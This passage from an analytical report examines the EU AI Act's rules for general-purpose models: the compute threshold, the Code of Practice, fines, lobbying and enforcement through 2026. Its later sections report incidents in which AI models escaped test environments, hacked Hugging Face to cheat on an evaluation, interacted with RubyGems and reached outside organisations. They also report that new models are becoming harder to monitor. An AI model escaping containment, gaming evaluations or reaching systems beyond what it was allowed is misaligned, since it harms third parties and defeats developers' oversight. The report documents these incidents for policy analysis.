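The compute threshold is easy to apply, but the concepts behind it are less clear, and Kutterer criticised them as "tautologically structured". The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). Article 51 then classes a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can therefore place a model in the upper tier because it is advanced, without identifying any harm it might do.

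Kutterer also asked what the word "specific" excludes. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed risks such as bias, disinformation and help with cyberattacks, but researchers had already found most of them in smaller models. The newly observed risk came from combining GPT-4 with other systems, which allowed it to find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. On a strict reading of "specific", only a risk of this kind would count as systemic. The Commission's draft recital on systemic risk supports a broader reading, since it mentions disinformation and discrimination, but a recital cannot override an article.

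This design is defensible, since the classification triggers a duty to look for risks, and lawmakers who do not yet know what the most capable models can do need some proxy for danger. The circularity matters more when a provider contests its classification, because the provider has to prove the absence of something the law barely defines. Kutterer expected this ambiguity to make such challenges more likely.

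### Codes of practice and fines

The three governments had wanted codes to replace legal duties. In the final law, a code of practice is one way for a provider to show that it meets its legal duties. The AI Office helps industry write the code, with national governments, civil society and researchers taking part. If the code is inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead. A provider that declines to sign must either show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means or follow a European technical standard once one exists.

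This gives companies much of the flexibility that the governments asked for, since a code can go into technical detail and change faster than a law. But a company that leaves the code still has the same duties, so it cannot drop them as X dropped its commitments on disinformation.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made in a code. Providers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

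The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in sales, but for a start-up with €10 million, it is €15 million, or one and a half times its annual revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up that much. Still, relative to revenue, the limit is much harsher for small developers, the companies that France and Germany most wanted to protect.

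The Commission could not impose fines during the first year, until 2 August 2026. The non-paper's delay before sanctions had no fixed end.

### Who prevailed

The final law took something from both sides:

| | Parliament's June text | The non-paper | The final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the duties | The Act | Codes of conduct | The Act, with codes of practice as one way to show compliance |
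| Documentation | Extensive, and usable by customers for their own compliance | A model card based on best practice | Extensive, and usable by customers for their own compliance, with an exemption for most open-source models |
| Reducing risks | Every developer | No duty | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for suitability and bias, and a summary of copyrighted material | No specific duty | A copyright policy and a summary of all training content |
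| Supervision | National authorities | Possibly an AI governance body | Mainly the AI Office |
| Penalties | Legal penalties | Publicity, and possibly sanctions later | Fines, after a first year without them |

Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on models, while the Council got more of what it wanted on security. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the agreement a major victory for the big technology companies. It said negotiators had removed most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, in the final talks and left only transparency rules for most models. It added that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in early 2024.

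These verdicts differ partly because their starting points differ. Parliament lost a great deal compared with the June text, since most developers no longer had to reduce risks, check their data for bias or make their models interpretable. But Parliament had already given up much of this before the trilogue began, and the final law contains nearly everything in its counter-offer of 27 November. The result is clearly a victory for Parliament when compared with the non-paper, which would have created no enforceable duties at first.

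Corporate Europe Observatory is largely right about the lower tier, but it understates the requirements of the upper tier, where developers have to find and reduce risks as well as disclose them. The effect of those requirements depended on how many models they covered. During the talks, TechCrunch also expected very few existing models to qualify and thought that Mistral's lobbying had "softened the regulatory blow". Its report survives as AIPressRoom's *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*.

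The European start-ups were content with the final Act. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line". Their reaction supports the view that their lobbying worked. It also weakens their earlier case against any binding rules on models, because the Act they accepted included such rules, backed by fines.

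Kutterer's more mixed reading fits the text best. In her view, the agreement took much of its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council, and borrowed from two other EU laws. Like the agreement, the Digital Services Act sets basic duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for the largest, and the Digital Markets Act gives companies a similar right to contest their classification. Even the governments' model card had some influence, as the drafts of 28 November and 6 December both included a note to mention model cards in a recital on technical documentation.

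She saw the model rules as an extension of the risk-based approach and noted that they bind a small number of companies, while everyone who builds on those companies' models benefits from the information. She objected that the transparency rules cover only general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model has a legal right to information from its supplier, but a company that uses a model designed only to rank CVs must negotiate for it by contract, even though biased training data can distort both models.

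## What has happened since on the points in dispute

### Promises without penalties

Benifei objected that companies would have no incentive to respect rules they set for themselves. The best evidence on this comes from the United States, where 16 AI companies have made eight voluntary commitments to the White House since July 2023. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, to publish the models' capabilities and limits, and to protect the weights, the learned parameters that a thief could copy to run the model.

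In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average in the published version was 54%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, did best, each scoring at least 60%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

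The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero. Some of that silence is sensible, since publishing security details can help attackers. But it exposes a weakness in the French, German and Italian plan. The plan's only immediate penalty was publicity, and outsiders can't report a breach they can't see. The plan was stricter than the White House pledges in one respect, as it made model cards compulsory and suggested a body that could check them. Wang and colleagues also found that the pledges were vague and had no monitoring mechanism, so a better-drafted code might have produced better scores.

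The study has no comparison group of similar companies with similar duties backed by fines. A legal duty does not guarantee compliance either. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the AI Act required OpenAI to report this, and the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not. One missing report is weak evidence, but OpenAI had the best record on voluntary pledges and still failed to follow a legal rule that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines.

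### Writing the Code of Practice

The three governments had warned against "un-tested norms" for models, and the Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code in four working groups coordinated by the AI Office. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, campaign groups and national authorities. After drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, the Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The duties it covers took effect about three weeks after its release.

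The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency**, for all providers, contains a standard form for documenting a model. A company that builds on the model can also ask for further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the provider has 14 days to supply it.
- **Copyright**, also for all providers, asks for a policy that follows EU copyright law and for steps to reduce the risk that a model's output infringes it.
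- **Safety and Security** covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a provider must identify its risks, work out how they could cause harm, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also secure the model, track and report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusions.

Unlike the non-paper, the 14-day rule lets the hiring company from the earlier example ask its supplier whether tests found a bias against older applicants, and gives it a deadline to cite if the supplier stalls.

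Because the norms are untested, the safety chapter regulates the procedure more than the result. Nobody has an agreed measure of how much risk from an advanced model is too much, so each provider sets its own limit, but it must do so in advance and in measurable terms. This makes the limit harder to relax when a launch is approaching. The approach is workable, but fairly close to self-regulation on the most important question. The main difference is that the AI Office sees the provider's reasoning and can challenge it.

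The Code is stricter on outside testing than Parliament's June 2023 text, which mentioned independent experts only as an option. Signatories must have outside evaluators test their models, unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is as safe as one that already complies. But they have to publish summaries of their safety reports only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the EU market, and only to the extent needed to manage the risk.

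### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

The drafting reopened the question of which harms a developer has to look for. According to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, companies were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk under the first draft. The second draft dropped the word "disinformation" but kept large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third listed risks to democracy and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration", and the official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess".

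On 25 March eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Benifei, Voss and van Sparrentak signed, and so did Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member governments during the Spanish presidency. Her signature makes the letter hard to dismiss as Parliament's attempt to recover what it had lost in December 2023. The signatories wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement, and called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

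Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the upper tier with the question of which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in that tier. Once it is there, its provider must assess every systemic risk, which the Act expressly defines to include harm to fundamental rights. This is a strong reading, but the definition also contains the word "specific", which Kutterer had warned could exclude harms that smaller models also cause. The drafters therefore had some legal basis for treating discrimination differently.

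Benifei told Meyer that American pressure might explain the change, and that giving in was naive because "it would never be enough" for the Trump administration. He had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and expected improvements.

He got some of what he wanted in the final Code, which names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is not on the fixed list, so a provider has more room to conclude that its model poses no such risk. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, who together chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the "compromise" as a necessary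 first layer of protection but worried about how it would be implemented.

The episode also revived the argument about leaving the rules on models to a later body, which Benifei had called "not the desired scenario" in November 2023. Although Parliament got the duties it sought into the Act, what they meant in practice depended on a text that its members could lobby over but never voted on.

### Who signed

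Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either. Even so, the European Commission counts most providers of the most advanced models as signatories.

The number of competitors that signed suggests that the duties are at least practicable, but does not show how much they improve safety. The refusals also bear on the 2023 dispute, because under a regime that consisted only of a code, Meta's refusal could have left it with no duties beyond the compulsory model card. Under the Act, Meta still has the same duties as the companies that signed, and xAI still has to follow the rules on transparency and copyright.

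### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

France and Germany had feared that rules on models would severely harm their own developers. In February 2024, a few weeks after the member governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began offering Mistral's models on its cloud service. This was awkward for a company that had campaigned against "US regulatory capture", although the investment was small and gave Microsoft no control. The deal mostly reflects Mistral's need for customers and computing power, which it could not easily find in Europe.

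Mistral has since grown quickly. In September 2025, a month after the duties on models took effect, it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha's Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company concentrated on helping businesses and public authorities use AI. The duties on models would not apply for another eleven months, so Aleph Alpha cannot have been struggling with the cost of compliance. Investors may have expected that cost and held back, but the expense of competing with far richer American developers is a simpler explanation.

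Mistral's success does not show that the rules did no harm. Nobody can observe how Mistral would have fared without them, and it raised its money during a boom in AI investment. It might have grown faster under a code of conduct. Aleph Alpha's retreat is no better as evidence that the rules did harm, because the same law applied to Mistral. Neither case accounts for founders who decided not to start a developer in Europe at all. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would have to compare many developers inside and outside the EU, before and after August 2025, and allow for the fact that foreign companies selling in Europe face the same duties.

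A more modest approach would be to measure what companies spend on documentation, testing and lawyers, but there is still little evidence on this. Stanford CRFM's rough estimate from 2023 was for proposed rules. The strongest claims about cost were that the Act would kill Mistral or make European development impossible, and these were plainly wrong. The weaker claim that small developers pay proportionately more to comply remains plausible but largely unmeasured.

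### The compute threshold

In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory found that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers had released more than 30 models above it. Such counts are estimates because few developers disclose their training compute, and the number has certainly risen since. The upper tier therefore now contains many models, although critics of the December deal had feared it would be almost empty. Fewer companies than models are in the tier, because each leading developer has released several.

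Industry groups had argued that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, bears them out. It performed about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

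or about a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually. Meanwhile, some older models above the line are now far behind the leaders, and under the law's own definition, which refers to the most advanced models, they may no longer belong in the upper tier.

Whether this is a serious fault depends on the purpose of the tier. If the tier is meant to identify the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as models improve. If it is meant to cover dangerous models, a rising threshold would exempt some of them, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. The Act's definition follows the first purpose, and its list of harms partly follows the second.

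The 10^26 threshold the governments preferred would have missed even more models, including many that were leading models when released. The companies behind the 2026 incidents are among the largest developers, so those incidents provide little evidence about where the threshold should be. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter, provided the Commission uses its power to add models below the threshold.

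### The amendments of 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Several groups on the right and Renew, Tudorache's former group, wanted more simplification, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The package entered into force on 27 July (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

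The main change was a delay for high-risk systems. Most requirements for these systems, which include hiring tools, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the deadline is August 2028. The package also bans tools that make sexualised fake images of people without their consent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) listed the main points of the political agreement, and none of them reduced the duties of model providers or moved the compute threshold.

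The rules for models took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk applications, partly because the technical standards were not ready. This is nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, when they wanted binding rules for applications and codes of conduct for models. Regulating uses was evidently not as easy as its supporters had suggested. The hiring company now has until December 2027 to make its tool comply, but its supplier must already give it the documentation.

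The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, according to the European Parliament. One regulator can therefore examine both GPT models and ChatGPT, so the distinction between model and system matters less in practice than it did in the non-paper.

### Enforcement since August 2026

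During the year without fines, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk assessments with providers. It still prefers these dialogues, but since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information and access to models, require changes, impose fines and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 employees in the days before it gained these powers.

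The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, and that most questions concerned safety and copyright. The AI Office asked how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

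These questions followed several incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and Google reported a similar case in September.

The incidents undermine the claim that risk arises only when people apply AI to a specific use. The harm occurred while developers were testing their own models, and no customer's application was involved, so rules for hiring software or medical devices would not have applied.

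The Act's rules may not cover unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, organised around putting things on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Act also exempts research, much as Parliament's negotiators had offered in November 2023. The Commission maintains that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

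Benifei agrees that the Commission has the necessary powers. He told Soares that the AI Office now needs "political backing, resources, and technical expertise", along with clearer rules and fines large enough to deter companies. Others doubt that the office can check what companies tell it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties still rest on self-declarations. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, made the same criticism of model cards in 2023.

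In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.
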